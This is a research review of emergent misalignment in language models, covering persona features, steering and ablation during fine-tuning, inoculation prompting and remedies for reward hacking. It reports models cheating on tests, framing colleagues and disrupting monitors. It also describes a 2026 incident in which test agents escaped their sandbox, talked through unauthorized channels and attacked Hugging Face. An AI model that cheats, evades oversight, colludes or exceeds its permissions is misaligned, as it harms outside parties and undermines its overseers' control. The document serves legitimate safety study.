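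Next they had GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, use each page only as inspiration for a new question and answer. After fine-tuning on these synthetic pairs, 10.4% of Gemma 3's answers were misaligned and fewer than 10% were incoherent. Pairs made from one Gemma model's pages also caused misalignment in the other. These misalignment rates are well below the 25% to 35% that harmful advice produced in Gemma 3.

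Some of this effect came from how they made the pairs, because pairs based on random web pages also made 4.0% of Gemma 3's answers misaligned. Vetter and colleagues conclude that the content of the chosen pages accounts for most of the effect. This holds for Gemma 3, where the content adds 6.5 of the 10.4 points, but in Gemma 2 it adds less than half. Under the same training settings, Gemma 2's rates were 6.3% with the chosen pages and 3.8% with random ones.

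One possible explanation is that a villainous answer in the assistant's place teaches a model that the assistant talks like a villain, while a web page about a villain only teaches it that villains exist, which it had already learned. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches a persona from pre-training to the assistant's role. But their synthetic pairs differed from the web pages both in their question-and-answer form and in being phrased by a language model. Researchers could separate these two differences by having people write villainous answers to users' questions and training on those.

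Wang and colleagues also had little success causing emergent misalignment with human-written data. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o on real datasets of faulty code and wrong answers, it gave misaligned answers mainly when it was also becoming incoherent. Correct human answers had nearly the same effect, and the toxic persona feature was barely active in either case. It is therefore unclear whether ordinary mistakes in human data could cause emergent misalignment. Developers who fine-tune on model-written text have more reason to worry.

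### Two upstream causes

Taken together, these experiments point to two upstream causes. Pre-training supplied the persona feature, and fine-tuning strengthened it and attached it to the assistant.

There is good evidence that the feature comes from pre-training, though its exact source is unknown. The sparse autoencoder that found it in GPT-4o was trained only on the base model's activations, and steering with the feature worked in a GPT-4o that had not undergone the bad fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a base version of Qwen, without any assistant training, and it became misaligned after training on insecure code but not on secure code. Because the model answered everything with code, they had to put their questions inside a programming task, so the exact rates are uncertain. But the result makes it unlikely that later safety training created the problem.

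Phenylketonuria works the same way. A child is harmed only if they have both the faulty gene and a normal diet, so it makes no sense to ask what percentage of the harm is due to the gene. Similarly, a model becomes misaligned only if it has both a malicious persona to draw on and training that rewards drawing on it. Removing either would prevent the misalignment.

The fine-tuning data are the easier cause for a developer to remove. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers in different proportions and found that misalignment appeared once about 25% of the health advice, or 75% of the code, was bad. The toxic persona feature's activation rose when only 5% of the data was bad and the model still passed every test. A developer who tracked the feature during training could therefore find the bad data before the model failed a test.

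However, clean fine-tuning data protect only the model trained on them. The persona remains, and fine-tuning on other bad examples, such as insecure code, wrong advice in eight fields or lists of numbers, can still bring it out. Filtering pre-training data might remove the persona for good, but a model never trained on text about villains may be worse at writing fiction or recognizing a threat. Wang and colleagues also cite research in which models trained on more toxic text were easier to detoxify afterward.

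### Repair by a few good examples

Developers can reduce a model's misalignment by training it further on good answers. Wang and colleagues took the model they had fine-tuned on insecure code, which gave misaligned answers 17.7% of the time, and trained it on secure code. After 35 steps with four examples each, the rate was 0.1%. Training on correct health advice instead, which is unrelated to code, lowered the rate to 0.5%. OpenAI gives the number of examples needed as 120 in one place and 200 in another, both far fewer than the 6,000 that caused the misalignment.

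The model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Retraining on health advice seems to have stopped the misbehavior from spreading without fully removing the original tendency to write insecure code. On a broader set of tests, every kind of misbehavior declined, but some kinds had not returned to their original level after 180 steps.

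Unlike steering, this repair needs no upkeep and no knowledge of the feature. In the simple calculation above, good answers are more probable when *m* is low, so training on them brings *m* back down. OpenAI likewise reports that training on correct answers suppresses the persona feature. But suppressing the feature does not remove it, and if so few good examples can suppress it, a few bad ones might reactivate it. Engineers could check by training the repaired model and an untouched GPT-4o on the same small set of insecure code and seeing which becomes misaligned first.

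Stopping training early seems a less promising way to prevent the misalignment. Betley and colleagues tested another model every ten steps as it learned to write insecure code, and concluded that ending the training sooner would not separate that skill from the misalignment.

### An unusually easy case

Most of this research relies on models fine-tuned briefly on a single kind of example. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) report in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that such training leaves unusually clear traces. They studied 33 narrowly trained models, six of them emergently misaligned. They ran each model and its original version on ordinary web text and averaged the difference in activations over the first five positions. The difference indicated what the model had been trained on, even though the text was unrelated to the training. For example,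 when they added the difference to the activations of a model trained on risky financial advice and asked it for a joke about a barista, it talked about high-growth stocks.

Minder and colleagues gave these differences to an AI agent and asked it what each model had learned. When it could ask the model five questions, the agent identified the general aim of the training in 91% of cases. An agent that could ask fifty questions but did not see the differences identified it in 39%.

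They think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about finance, the model can lower its loss by leaning toward finance whatever the input. When they mixed an equal amount of unrelated text into the training data for models taught false facts, the agent could no longer work out the aim of the training. Broad training, like that used to turn a base model into a chatbot, left few or no traces.

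The evidence for the toxic persona still holds. The feature became more active after training on incorrect answers in nine fields but not after training on correct ones, so it can't merely reflect the topic, and steering showed that it affects behavior. The warning is about how easy such a feature is to find. Wang and colleagues say that their case was relatively simple. They already knew what the misbehavior was, could produce it at will, and had the model from just before a short round of training.

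Finding the feature behind the goblins would have been harder. OpenAI trained those models on many kinds of data and several reward signals at once, so comparing the versions would probably have turned up many changes unrelated to goblins. Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect that, after such broad training, even fewer of the features that changed most would matter.

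## Removing the persona feature during training and after it

In most of the emergent misalignment experiments described so far, researchers steered a persona feature after training had ended. Other researchers have edited such features during fine-tuning, then removed the edit before testing the model. An edit that weakens a trait in a finished model may strengthen it if made during training.

### Adding a trait to keep it out

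In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen and colleagues obtain a feature for a character trait from only a written description of the trait. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), which uses their method for comparison, describes running the model with five pairs of prompts, where one prompt in each pair brings out the trait and the other suppresses it. The persona vector is the average difference in activations between the two kinds of prompt.

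*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) compares two uses of such a vector. Ordinary steering subtracts the vector while a model generates text. Preventative steering adds it at one layer during every step of fine-tuning on examples of the bad trait, and stops before anyone uses the model. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), adding the vector can prevent the trait because the model then doesn't need to shift in that direction to fit the data. Inoculation prompting, covered in the next section, is meant to have the same effect using a written instruction.

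A simplified calculation shows the effect. Let *z* be the strength of the trait that the model's own weights produce, and let it start at 0. Suppose the bad training answers are most probable when the total strength is 10. If researchers add *s* from outside, training reduces

(10 − (*z* + *s*))²

and ends with *z* = 10 − *s*. Without steering, the weights learn to produce the full 10. If researchers add 10, the loss is already as low as it can go, so *z* stays at 0, and the trait is absent once they lift the steering. If they subtract 4 instead, training has to make up the difference and *z* rises to 14.

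A more obvious method is to penalize the model for moving along the persona vector. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that Chen and colleagues tried this and that it failed because training represented the trait along other directions instead. Under the penalty, the model can still lower its loss by becoming more malicious, which preventative steering prevents.

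### Taking the direction away

In concept ablation fine-tuning, Casademunt and colleagues (2025) ablate directions at every training step, then stop ablating them before testing the model. In the simplified calculation, *z* no longer affects the loss, so the loss produces no gradient to change it. The model has to fit the bad answers in some other way.

*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports results for two open models trained on insecure code. Concept ablation reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B. But according to Nadaf, researchers can find the directions to ablate only by comparing the original model with one that has already become misaligned, so they have to cause the misalignment once before they can prevent it.

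Drake and Eberstadt repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-32B with a single direction. After fine-tuning on insecure code, 4.75% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. When they ablated the persona direction during training, the rate was 1.6%, compared with 4.4% when they ablated a random direction. The model still wrote insecure code in 8.0% of its usable code answers, compared with 10.4% with the random ablation. They ran each version only once, but the result suggests that the ability to write insecure code does not depend on the broader misalignment.

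Like Wang and colleagues, they think that strengthening the persona is an easy way to lower the loss. They found that adding the persona direction before fine-tuning lowers the loss on insecure code more than on secure code. If researchers prevent the persona from being strengthened, the model has to learn the narrow skill separately.

If the same explanation is right, a model with more freedom to change should rely less on the persona. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones, with a higher rank meaning more added weights. At rank 1, training on insecure code made 10.4% of Qwen2.5-32B's answers misaligned. The rate was 1.3% at rank 64, and 0.3% when Drake and Eberstadt let training change every weight. So a feature that mediates a fault under one training method can barely matter under another, even when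 the data are identical. This pattern may not hold for other models, since the same code misaligned GPT-4o when OpenAI fine-tuned all of its weights.

### Nadaf's experiment

Nadaf, an independent researcher, looked for the persona in a model that nobody had yet misaligned. He had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct answer questions about medicine, finance, sports and code under a neutral prompt. He then ran the model over each answer twice, once after a prompt that described the writer as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that described the writer as careful. Because the answer was word for word the same both times, any difference in the activations had to come from the prompts.

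He summarized these differences with four directions for each subject. The directions for different subjects overlapped about 657 times as much as random ones would, so the model seems to represent a reckless doctor and a reckless programmer in partly the same way. For the next step he extracted up to four directions at each of three middle layers. Together, the four directions at a layer form a subspace, and projecting it out means removing all four:

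*h* − (*h·v*₁)*v*₁ − … − (*h·v*₄)*v*₄

Nadaf applied this projection throughout fine-tuning on risky financial advice, then stopped applying it and tested the model on unrelated questions. Ordinary fine-tuning led to 27.7% misaligned answers, while fine-tuning with the persona subspace projected out led to none in 2,100. When he instead projected out the same number of random directions, the rate was 27.5%.

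The result held in several variations. After a second pass through the same training data, 0.024% of answers were misaligned with the projection, against 25.3% without it. Training on reckless advice about extreme sports gave 0.0% with the projection and 25.9% without it. The persona directions overlap with the model's direction for its normal assistant role, so the projection might have worked by disturbing that role. Nadaf tested this by removing the overlap and again found no misaligned answers.

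He also tried the reverse, adding one persona direction per layer to the original model without any fine-tuning. As he increased the strength, the share of misaligned answers rose from zero to 45.4%, while nearly all the answers stayed coherent. A random direction of the same size had no such effect.

The random directions are a weaker control than they look, because most directions in a 5,120-dimensional space carry very little of the model's activity, while the persona directions carry much more. Removing any four directions that carry a lot of activity might have disrupted the training. Nadaf says he did not run a control matched for activity.

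### What the protected model failed to learn

The ordinary model gave reckless advice in 90.2% of the graded answers about finance, and the protected model gave none. The projection therefore failed a requirement Nadaf had set in advance, that it leave the narrow behavior almost intact.

Nadaf points out a flaw in this measurement. The same judge scores both kinds of answer for alignment, and reckless financial advice is itself misaligned, so any method that eliminates misaligned answers will appear to eliminate the narrow behavior too. A harmless fine-tune kept its trained behavior under the projection, but this was bound to happen because that behavior was not misaligned.

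Still, zero misaligned answers is less impressive than it sounds, because Nadaf's original model gave none either. A developer could get the same result by not training on the bad advice. Preventing misalignment during training is most useful when the model also learns something worth keeping from the data. Drake and Eberstadt's model came closer to that goal by learning to write insecure code with less general misalignment, but nobody wants that skill either. A better test would mix the bad examples with useful ones and measure how much the model learned from the useful ones.

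It's also unclear what the projection removed. The model may have avoided becoming malicious, or it may have been unable to represent a bad character at all during training. Asking the protected model to write dialogue for a villain could distinguish these explanations, but Nadaf did not run such a test.

### The same projection on a finished model

Nadaf then applied the projection to a misaligned model that other researchers had published, this time only while the model generated answers. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.9% to 17.7%. He estimates the relative reduction at 36%, with a margin of error from 17% to 52%. Removing random directions instead made no difference.

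The projection therefore prevented all of the misalignment when applied during training, but removed only about a third of it when applied afterward. Either training had created other mechanisms that produced the bad answers, or the projection was too weak to fully block the persona in a trained model. Nadaf's data are not enough to tell which.

In other experiments, stronger edits can reduce misalignment further. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on bad medical advice, which made 21.4% of its answers misaligned. They then ablated a direction taken from that model's own misaligned answers. Ablating it in a few layers reduced the rate to 9.8%, and ablating it in all layers reduced the rate to 3.1% but also made the answers less coherent. Vetter and colleagues reduced the rate to close to 1% in copies of Gemma 2 trained on three different subjects by subtracting a single feature associated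 with megalomaniacal declarations, though subtraction may overshoot, as with OpenAI's persona feature.

The 36% is therefore not an upper limit on what an edit to a finished model can do. But if some of the remaining misalignment does follow other routes, those routes seem to have needed the persona to form. If training could have built them without it, the protected model should have shown some misalignment after Nadaf removed the projection, but it showed none.

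### Edits to the weights

Developers would rather change the weights once than keep editing the activations of a model in use. In each of Qwen2.5-14B's 48 layers, two weight matrices add their output to the activations passed from layer to layer. Nadaf tried to edit some of these matrices so that they would add nothing along the persona directions.

He first removed the persona directions from every update to the matrices during training. This barely changed the rate of misaligned answers, which was 26.6% with the restriction and 26.7% without it. Removing the directions during training is therefore not enough by itself, because the updates can still write along other directions, and later layers can turn the result into the same persona.

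He then tried three edits to weights that were no longer training. To measure their effects he compared probabilities instead of collecting new answers. For each question he took a misaligned answer and an aligned answer of similar length, and computed

*M* = log *p*(misaligned answer) − log *p*(aligned answer)

averaged over all the questions. A useful edit should lower *M* for unrelated questions without reducing the abilities that developers want to keep.

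Nadaf tried to remove a model's general tendency to be malicious but keep its ability to write a malicious character when asked. The method was to find a direction for the tendency, take out whatever it shared with the ability, and ablate the rest from the original model's weights. The edit damaged the ability more than the tendency. *M* fell by 0.23 on unrelated questions, while the corresponding measure for writing villains fell by 0.46.

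In a second edit, Nadaf took the changes that fine-tuning had made to three misaligned models and subtracted the part that lay along the persona directions. That part was only 0.3% of the total change, and subtracting it did not reduce general misalignment more than it reduced the narrow behavior in any model. The last edit projected the persona directions out of six matrices in the original model, and Nadaf used it to develop a test for whether an edit had removed a tendency or only suppressed it.

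### A test for suppression

If an edit has really removed a tendency, Nadaf argues, bringing it back should be harder. His test has four steps:

1. Add the persona direction to the activations of the unedited model at increasing strengths, and record *M* each time.
2. Note the onset, which is the lowest strength at which *M* has risen by 4 from its starting value. A typical misaligned answer is then about 55 times as probable as before, relative to the aligned one, because *e*⁴ is about 55.
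3. Do the same with the edited model. A higher onset or a slower rise would be evidence of removal.
4. Extract the persona directions again from the edited model, in case the tendency has moved to a new place where the first three steps would miss it.

The edit failed. Both models reached the onset at the same strength, 15% of the activations' typical size, and *M* rose 1.21 times as fast after the edit. A random direction never produced the onset. When Nadaf extracted the persona again, about 97% of it lay inside the subspace he had cleared.

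Nadaf had edited six of the 96 matrices that write to the activations, and the other 90 could still write along the same directions. The model had no further training, so it did not relearn them. The 97% shows that the edited model still represents a reckless speaker in the same place, but not how strongly.

The test is also very demanding because it supplies the persona from outside and checks whether the model responds. A patient cured of a stomach infection could still get an ulcer if someone added enough acid, but that would not show that the antibiotics had failed. Nadaf's comparison model was the original, healthy Qwen, so an edit that returned a misaligned model exactly to its original state would also fail. To pass, the model would have to respond less to the persona than it did before it was trained on bad advice. That is a reasonable goal for undoing the effect of pre-training,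 but repairing the fine-tuning does not require it.

Nadaf ran the test only on this weight edit, so it gives no evidence about the model he had protected during training. He also gave the edited model a prompt that invited bad behavior. *M* rose, but the paper's main text puts it above the onset threshold while the appendix puts it below.

Nadaf tried three ways of editing the weights after training and concluded that none of them is a defense. This conclusion is narrow because all three edits targeted the same set of directions in the weights, and those directions had little to do with where fine-tuning makes its changes. In an ordinary fine-tune, he found about 17% of the change to these matrices in a different set of eight directions, compared with the 0.16% expected by chance. He never removed those eight directions from a finished model. Blocking them during training lowered the rate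 of misaligned answers only from 22.6% to 20.9% and made the model much less able to write villains.

All these results come from one author and one moderately sized model, and the three weight edits made after training were assessed only with *M*, not by having a judge read new answers. The results are good reason to distrust a weight edit tested only by counting bad answers, but they don't show that every such edit will fail.

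### When steering away made things worse

Drake and Eberstadt subtracted the persona direction during training, which is the opposite of preventative steering. They fine-tuned all of Qwen2.5-7B's weights on bad medical advice, then removed the steering. In their first run, 24.0% of answers were misaligned without steering, 37.8% with moderate subtraction, and 51.2% with subtraction twice as strong. Across three runs, the stronger subtraction raised the average rate from 24.2% to 49.7%. Subtracting a random direction gave rates between 15.5% and 19.4%, so the increase was not due to disturbing the model in general.

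The researchers explain the increase as compensation. Subtracting the persona makes the bad answers less probable, so training strengthens the persona until it overcomes the subtraction. When the researchers stop steering, the extra strength remains. The same thing happens in the simplified calculation when *z* rises to 14. The larger increase under stronger subtraction also fits this explanation.

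Drake and Eberstadt think that removing a persona direction during training helps with examples like insecure code, whose harm is hidden and for which the persona is a shortcut. With openly harmful advice, they think the persona is part of a more widely distributed solution and removing it can backfire. But their experiments varied the removal method along with the type of data. They projected the direction out for the code and subtracted it for the medical advice.

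Nadaf's results suggest that the difference between projection and subtraction matters more. He trained on openly harmful advice about finance and sports, and projection prevented the misalignment both times. Projection makes the persona's strength irrelevant to the loss, while subtraction lets training lower the loss by increasing that strength. The two studies used models of different sizes and different kinds of fine-tuning, so the comparison is inconclusive. Repeating Drake and Eberstadt's medical experiment with projection instead of subtraction could settle the question.

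### Is an edit during training upstream?

Projecting out a feature during fine-tuning changes the training process, so it is literally an upstream change. It also shares an important property with a root-cause fix, in that the models did well when researchers tested them without the edit.

The argument against calling ablation during training an upstream fix is that the bad data remain. In the invented opening example, one team ablated a feature and then kept training on the faulty transcripts, which could bring the fault back. Nadaf's result suggests that the team might have avoided this by keeping the feature ablated during that training. But the transcripts would still be in the data for the next model, and someone would have to remember to protect that model too.

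The projection is more like the diet for phenylketonuria than like the ulcer treatments. Both the projection and the diet control a mediator during the period when it would do lasting damage, which for the model is while training is changing its weights. Both also have to resume if the danger returns, as the diet must when a woman with the disease becomes pregnant.

Removing the data has another advantage: nobody has to know which feature it would strengthen. A projection protects only against a fault that someone has anticipated. OpenAI could have blocked a direction for goblins during training only if it had suspected that rewarding playful answers would produce them. Even for a known fault, the right direction may vary with the data. Drake and Eberstadt extracted persona directions from models trained on bad examples from code, medicine, finance and sports, and found only a modest overlap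 between code and medicine and very little between the other pairs. Ablating the code direction did not help the model trained on medical advice. Nadaf's directions protected against both kinds of advice he tried, but he had included both subjects when he extracted them.

Neither approach removes the persona itself, which Drake and Eberstadt could detect even in the base version of Qwen2.5-32B. A model that learns nothing bad while the feature is projected out during training could probably still learn to use the persona.

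Nadaf kept the projection in place for the second pass through the data and does not report training the protected model further without it, so it is unclear how long the protection lasts once the projection is removed. His unprotected model gave misaligned answers 30% of the time after only a quarter of one pass. If the protected model is still as easy to misalign as the original, a little training on the same data without the projection would bring the misalignment back.

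## Reward hacking that spreads: changing the tasks, the training prompt or the behavior

In most experiments on emergent misalignment, researchers deliberately trained models on bad answers. A developer is more likely to cause the same problem accidentally, with programming tasks that a model can pass without solving them. Reinforcement learning then rewards the cheating, even though nobody wrote any bad examples. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that a model trained on such tasks also misbehaved in situations unrelated to programming. They compared remedies that change the tasks, the instructions the model sees during training, or its behavior afterward.

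### From cheating on tests to framing a colleague

The Anthropic study is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid and colleagues. "Production RL" means the tasks came from the reinforcement learning Anthropic uses for its own models. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes the Anthropic study's design and repeats it with open models at the UK AI Security Institute.

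The tasks are programming problems whose automatic tests have loopholes. For example, a program might exit and report success before the tests have checked anything. A model may never try such a trick unprompted, so the researchers told it about some. In one version, they described the cheats in the system prompt and asked the model not to use them. In the other, they first fine-tuned the model on invented news articles, research papers and blog posts about the cheats, and the prompt didn't mention them.

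Reinforcement learning then gave a high score to any program that passed, including those that passed by cheating. After the model had learned to cheat, the researchers ran six tests of wider misbehavior. One checked whether the model would disrupt a system that monitors it, and another checked whether it would frame a colleague.

Outsiders have neither the weights of Anthropic's misaligned model nor the details of its training, so Golechha and colleagues used two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of GPT-OSS, whose weights anyone can download. All four models learned to cheat when the prompt described the cheats. When the models knew of the cheats only from the invented documents, the Olmo models still learned to cheat but the GPT-OSS models did not.

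The wider misbehavior was much less consistent than the cheating. The Olmo models that had learned from documents scored between 5.7% and 12.8% overall, a score that works out as the average of the six tests. The smaller Olmo scored highest, mostly because it framed a colleague in 65% of trials on one test, which accounts for 10.8 of the 12.8 points. It misbehaved in at most 5.5% of trials on any other test. In a second run with a different random seed, it framed a colleague in 39% of trials.

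Fine-tuning on the documents alone also raised misalignment in the larger Olmo and the larger GPT-OSS, before any reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues saw no such rise in their model. Text about cheating may therefore be a second upstream cause, alongside the reward, in at least some models.

### Closing the loopholes

The most direct remedy is to change the tasks so that cheating no longer works. Golechha and colleagues in effect tested this by repeating the reinforcement learning with the cheats disabled and everything else the same. The larger Olmo model was significantly more misaligned after the training that rewarded cheating than after the training without cheats. The comparison is less clear for the smaller model, because it became slightly more misaligned even when it could not cheat.

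This comparison is good evidence that rewarded cheating causes some of the wider misbehavior in the larger Olmo. OpenAI did not report such a comparison for the goblins. Closing the loopholes also stops the cheating itself, which the other two remedies may not do.

Finding all the loopholes is hard, because a developer may have many thousands of tasks and a more capable model will find flaws that its predecessors missed.

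### Safety training afterward

A developer who discovers the cheating only after training can add ordinary safety training, which rewards helpful and harmless answers in conversations. The usual summary of Anthropic's result is that this repaired the model's behavior in chat but left misbehavior in agent tasks, where a model works through many steps with software tools. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) describe the finding more generally in *Conditional misalignment*, writing that the model's misalignment depended on the context after safety training.

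The same pattern appeared in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 after fine-tuning on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 harmless conversations. Both models could pass as aligned on the usual test questions. But when a prompt told them to format their answer as a Python string, a piece of text inside program code, they gave misaligned answers again, even after all 10,000 conversations.

This makes the repair by Wang and colleagues, which needed only a couple of hundred good examples, look less complete. They may have removed the misalignment from the model's answers to ordinary questions but not from its answers to prompts that resemble the original training.

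Mixing good examples with the bad ones has the same weakness. When 20% of the training data was insecure code and the rest was harmless conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time with the Python instruction. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes. The 20% that contained fish also contained poison. The model then gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, but never to one who was bored on a road trip.

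This is probably because harmless conversations contain nothing about fish or code, so a model can fit them perfectly without changing what it does in the situations where it learned to misbehave. If so, safety training should cover more kinds of situations, and MacDiarmid and colleagues found that more varied safety training worked. But the developer has to think of those situations in advance, and someone checking the fish model would have had little reason to ask about fishing trips.

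### Permission to cheat

In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction to the training prompt that permits or requests cheating, then removes it when training ends. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes this as modifying the prompt to explicitly justify the unwanted behavior. The loopholes and the scoring stay the same, so the model still cheats during training and earns high scores for it, but MacDiarmid and colleagues found that the wider misbehavior mostly did not appear.

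*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation, which it calls explaining away. Let *p* be the probability that the untrained model cheats under an ordinary prompt, and let *q* be the higher probability toward which the reward pushes it. The change that training has to make, on a logarithmic scale, is

log(*q*/*p*)

If the instruction raises the starting probability from *p* to *p′*, the change becomes

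log(*q*/*p′*) = log(*q*/*p*) − log(*p′*/*p*)

Suppose *p* is 0.01 and *q* is 0.8. Under an ordinary prompt, training has to raise the log probability of cheating by log 80, or about 4.4. If permission to cheat raises the starting probability to 0.4, training only has to add log 2, or about 0.7. The instruction provides the other 3.7, so training puts much less pressure on the model to cheat without permission. Preventative steering works similarly, but it supplies the trait through the activations.

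The same formula implies that a weak instruction protects poorly. If the instruction raises the probability only to 0.02, training still has to supply 3.7 of the 4.4. *Inoculation Adapters* reports that Wichers and colleagues, among the first to publish on the technique, found that instructions that bring out a trait more strongly also inoculate better. The instructions in *Inoculation Adapters* often failed to bring out bad medical advice, possibly because the original model refused to give any. The researchers tried ten rewordings of one instruction and kept the best, which told the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor".

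Inoculation also helps to identify the upstream cause. The reward for cheating is the same with and without the instruction, and the model learns to cheat either way. But the wider misbehavior depends on what the prompt said when the model earned the reward, so the reward can't be sufficient by itself to cause it. In the version of the experiment where the prompt forbids the cheats, rewarding a cheat also rewards disobedience, whereas the same program would be obedient if the prompt permitted it.

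The cheating and its spread are therefore separate problems with partly different causes. Inoculation changes a cause of the spread, the mismatch between the prompt's instructions and the rewarded behavior, but it doesn't close the loophole that causes the cheating. That may be enough for a developer who only wants to prevent sabotage, but one who wants working programs still has to fix the tests.

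### Where the protection gives out

An inoculated model has still learned the unwanted trait. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan and colleagues trained a model on insecure code under the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The finished model showed no emergent misalignment without a system prompt, or with one that asked for a helpful and honest assistant. The prompt "You are evil" easily brought out the misalignment. "You write insecure code" also did so to some degree, and even "You write secure code" had an effect.

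Dubiński and colleagues confirmed this on three sets of bad training examples. Inoculation removed the misalignment from the usual tests, but it came back when the test used the inoculation prompt or innocent prompts of a similar form, including some with the opposite meaning. They also retested the control experiment in which users asked for insecure code for educational purposes. Betley and colleagues had found no emergent misalignment in that experiment, but GPT-4.1 trained on the same data was significantly misaligned when the test prompt mentioned an educational purpose.

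The problem may be smaller for a company like Anthropic than these experiments suggest. They mostly trained models on examples written by another source, whereas in reinforcement learning a model trains on its own answers and usually writes out its reasoning first. When Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on its own answers, or added written reasoning to the examples, the hidden misalignment was generally lower but did not disappear.

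A related method links the bad behavior to an invented word instead of an ordinary instruction. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tests a model of this kind with several cues. On questions similar to those in training, its misalignment score rose from 0.21 with the default prompt to 0.38 when the prompt mentioned a sandbox, 0.43 for a simulation and 0.51 for quarantine. Prompts that negated the training instruction often had the same effect. Real prompts are likely to mention a sandbox, because that is the name for an isolated computer in which developers test models.

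It is also uncertain how much of the benefit comes from the permission to cheat. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Riché and Warncke attribute part of it to training under any fixed prompt, regardless of its content. This agrees with the goblin experiments by Zhao and colleagues, in which small models trained under one system prompt rarely mentioned goblins under others. To the extent that this explains inoculation, the technique confines a habit to the training prompt without changing what the model learns from the reward. Training one copy of the model with permission to cheat and another with an irrelevant sentence of the same length would separate the two effects.

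The evidence from reinforcement learning is mixed too. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* cites work by Wong and colleagues in which inoculation gave only partial protection against reward hacking. When Golechha and colleagues tried inoculation, the prompt that asked the model to cheat led to the highest average misalignment, the reverse of Anthropic's result. When a reader asked about this, they agreed that the low rates and wide margins of error make it hard to conclude much.

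Anthropic has nonetheless used inoculation in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, according to the summary of its risk reports in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*. This can be a sensible choice even if certain cues still trigger some misalignment, because Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculation often lowers the rate of misalignment even when the cue is present. But a good result on the usual tests is weak evidence of how a model will respond to prompts that resemble the training prompt, so developers have to test those as well.

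### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, estimates in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had not intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

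The agents had to exploit a specified flaw in a practice program and retrieve a hidden piece of data. This was impossible for many of the programs, and the agents began to look for ways to cheat. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names training as one of several causes of the model's behavior in the July tests. The company reviewed the model's earlier training and found increasing rates of elaborate cheating in a run that contributed to the model. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent gained access to the original, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI concludes that reinforcing such behavior "may have contributed" to what the model did in the tests.

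OpenAI's technical report describes two more habits that training rewarded. Agents increasingly probed parts of their environment that they were not supposed to use, particularly when the proper tools were missing or broken. In rare cases, they also found unofficial ways to communicate with one another. OpenAI believes this communication grew out of legitimate training in which agents work together through an official tool. During the run OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed about the same, but the rate of its more serious forms rose sharply.

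These findings make training a plausible cause, but OpenAI is right to word its claim cautiously. A model also becomes more capable during training, and a more capable model can cheat in more elaborate ways even if it is no more inclined to cheat. A stronger test would repeat part of the training with the loopholes closed, as Golechha and colleagues did with the Olmo models, and then give both versions the same impossible tasks.

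The tests themselves also contributed. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

OpenAI had also run the tests without the safeguards it gives its customers. In an evaluation it built after the incident, adding the system prompt and surrounding software from its products could reduce attacks on outside infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Like the instruction against goblins, these additions didn't change the model's weights.

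Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed its account of the training. METR's investigation did not cover the earlier training incidents, and OpenAI withheld some details about how it trained the internal model. One researcher told METR that training agents to collaborate could explain why they treated other agents' requests as instructions, but METR did not investigate this either. The Decoder reports that METR now wants independent experts to examine serious incidents, with permission to run the models involved and analyze their training data.

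### What OpenAI paused and changed

After the incident, OpenAI took the internal model out of use and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when OpenAI published its findings on August 26, 2026. A pause stops training from reinforcing the habits, but resuming with the same tasks and scores will reinforce them again.

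OpenAI therefore also plans to change what it rewards. More of its graders will assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did. They will reward an agent for recognizing a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. New training tasks will teach models to distrust unauthorized instructions and to stay within their original permissions during long tasks. The company is also adding material about safe conduct to its pre-training data and filtering out model-written text that could reinforce misbehavior.

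The reward for stopping needs careful design, because it could teach agents to give up on hard tasks. Suppose an agent earns 10 points for solving a task and 5 for reporting that it is broken. If the grader can't distinguish broken tasks from hard ones, the agent earns more on average by reporting any task it has less than a 50% chance of solving. OpenAI says it will reward agents for *correctly* identifying broken tasks, so its grading must distinguish the two. That may be difficult, because OpenAI didn't intend to set impossible tasks.

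### Did the model know?

Researchers have begun to use the term *model forensics* for investigating why a model took a harmful action. They distinguish mistakes, where the model doesn't recognize that it is causing harm, from misalignment, where it recognizes that the action goes against what its user or developer wants and takes it anyway.

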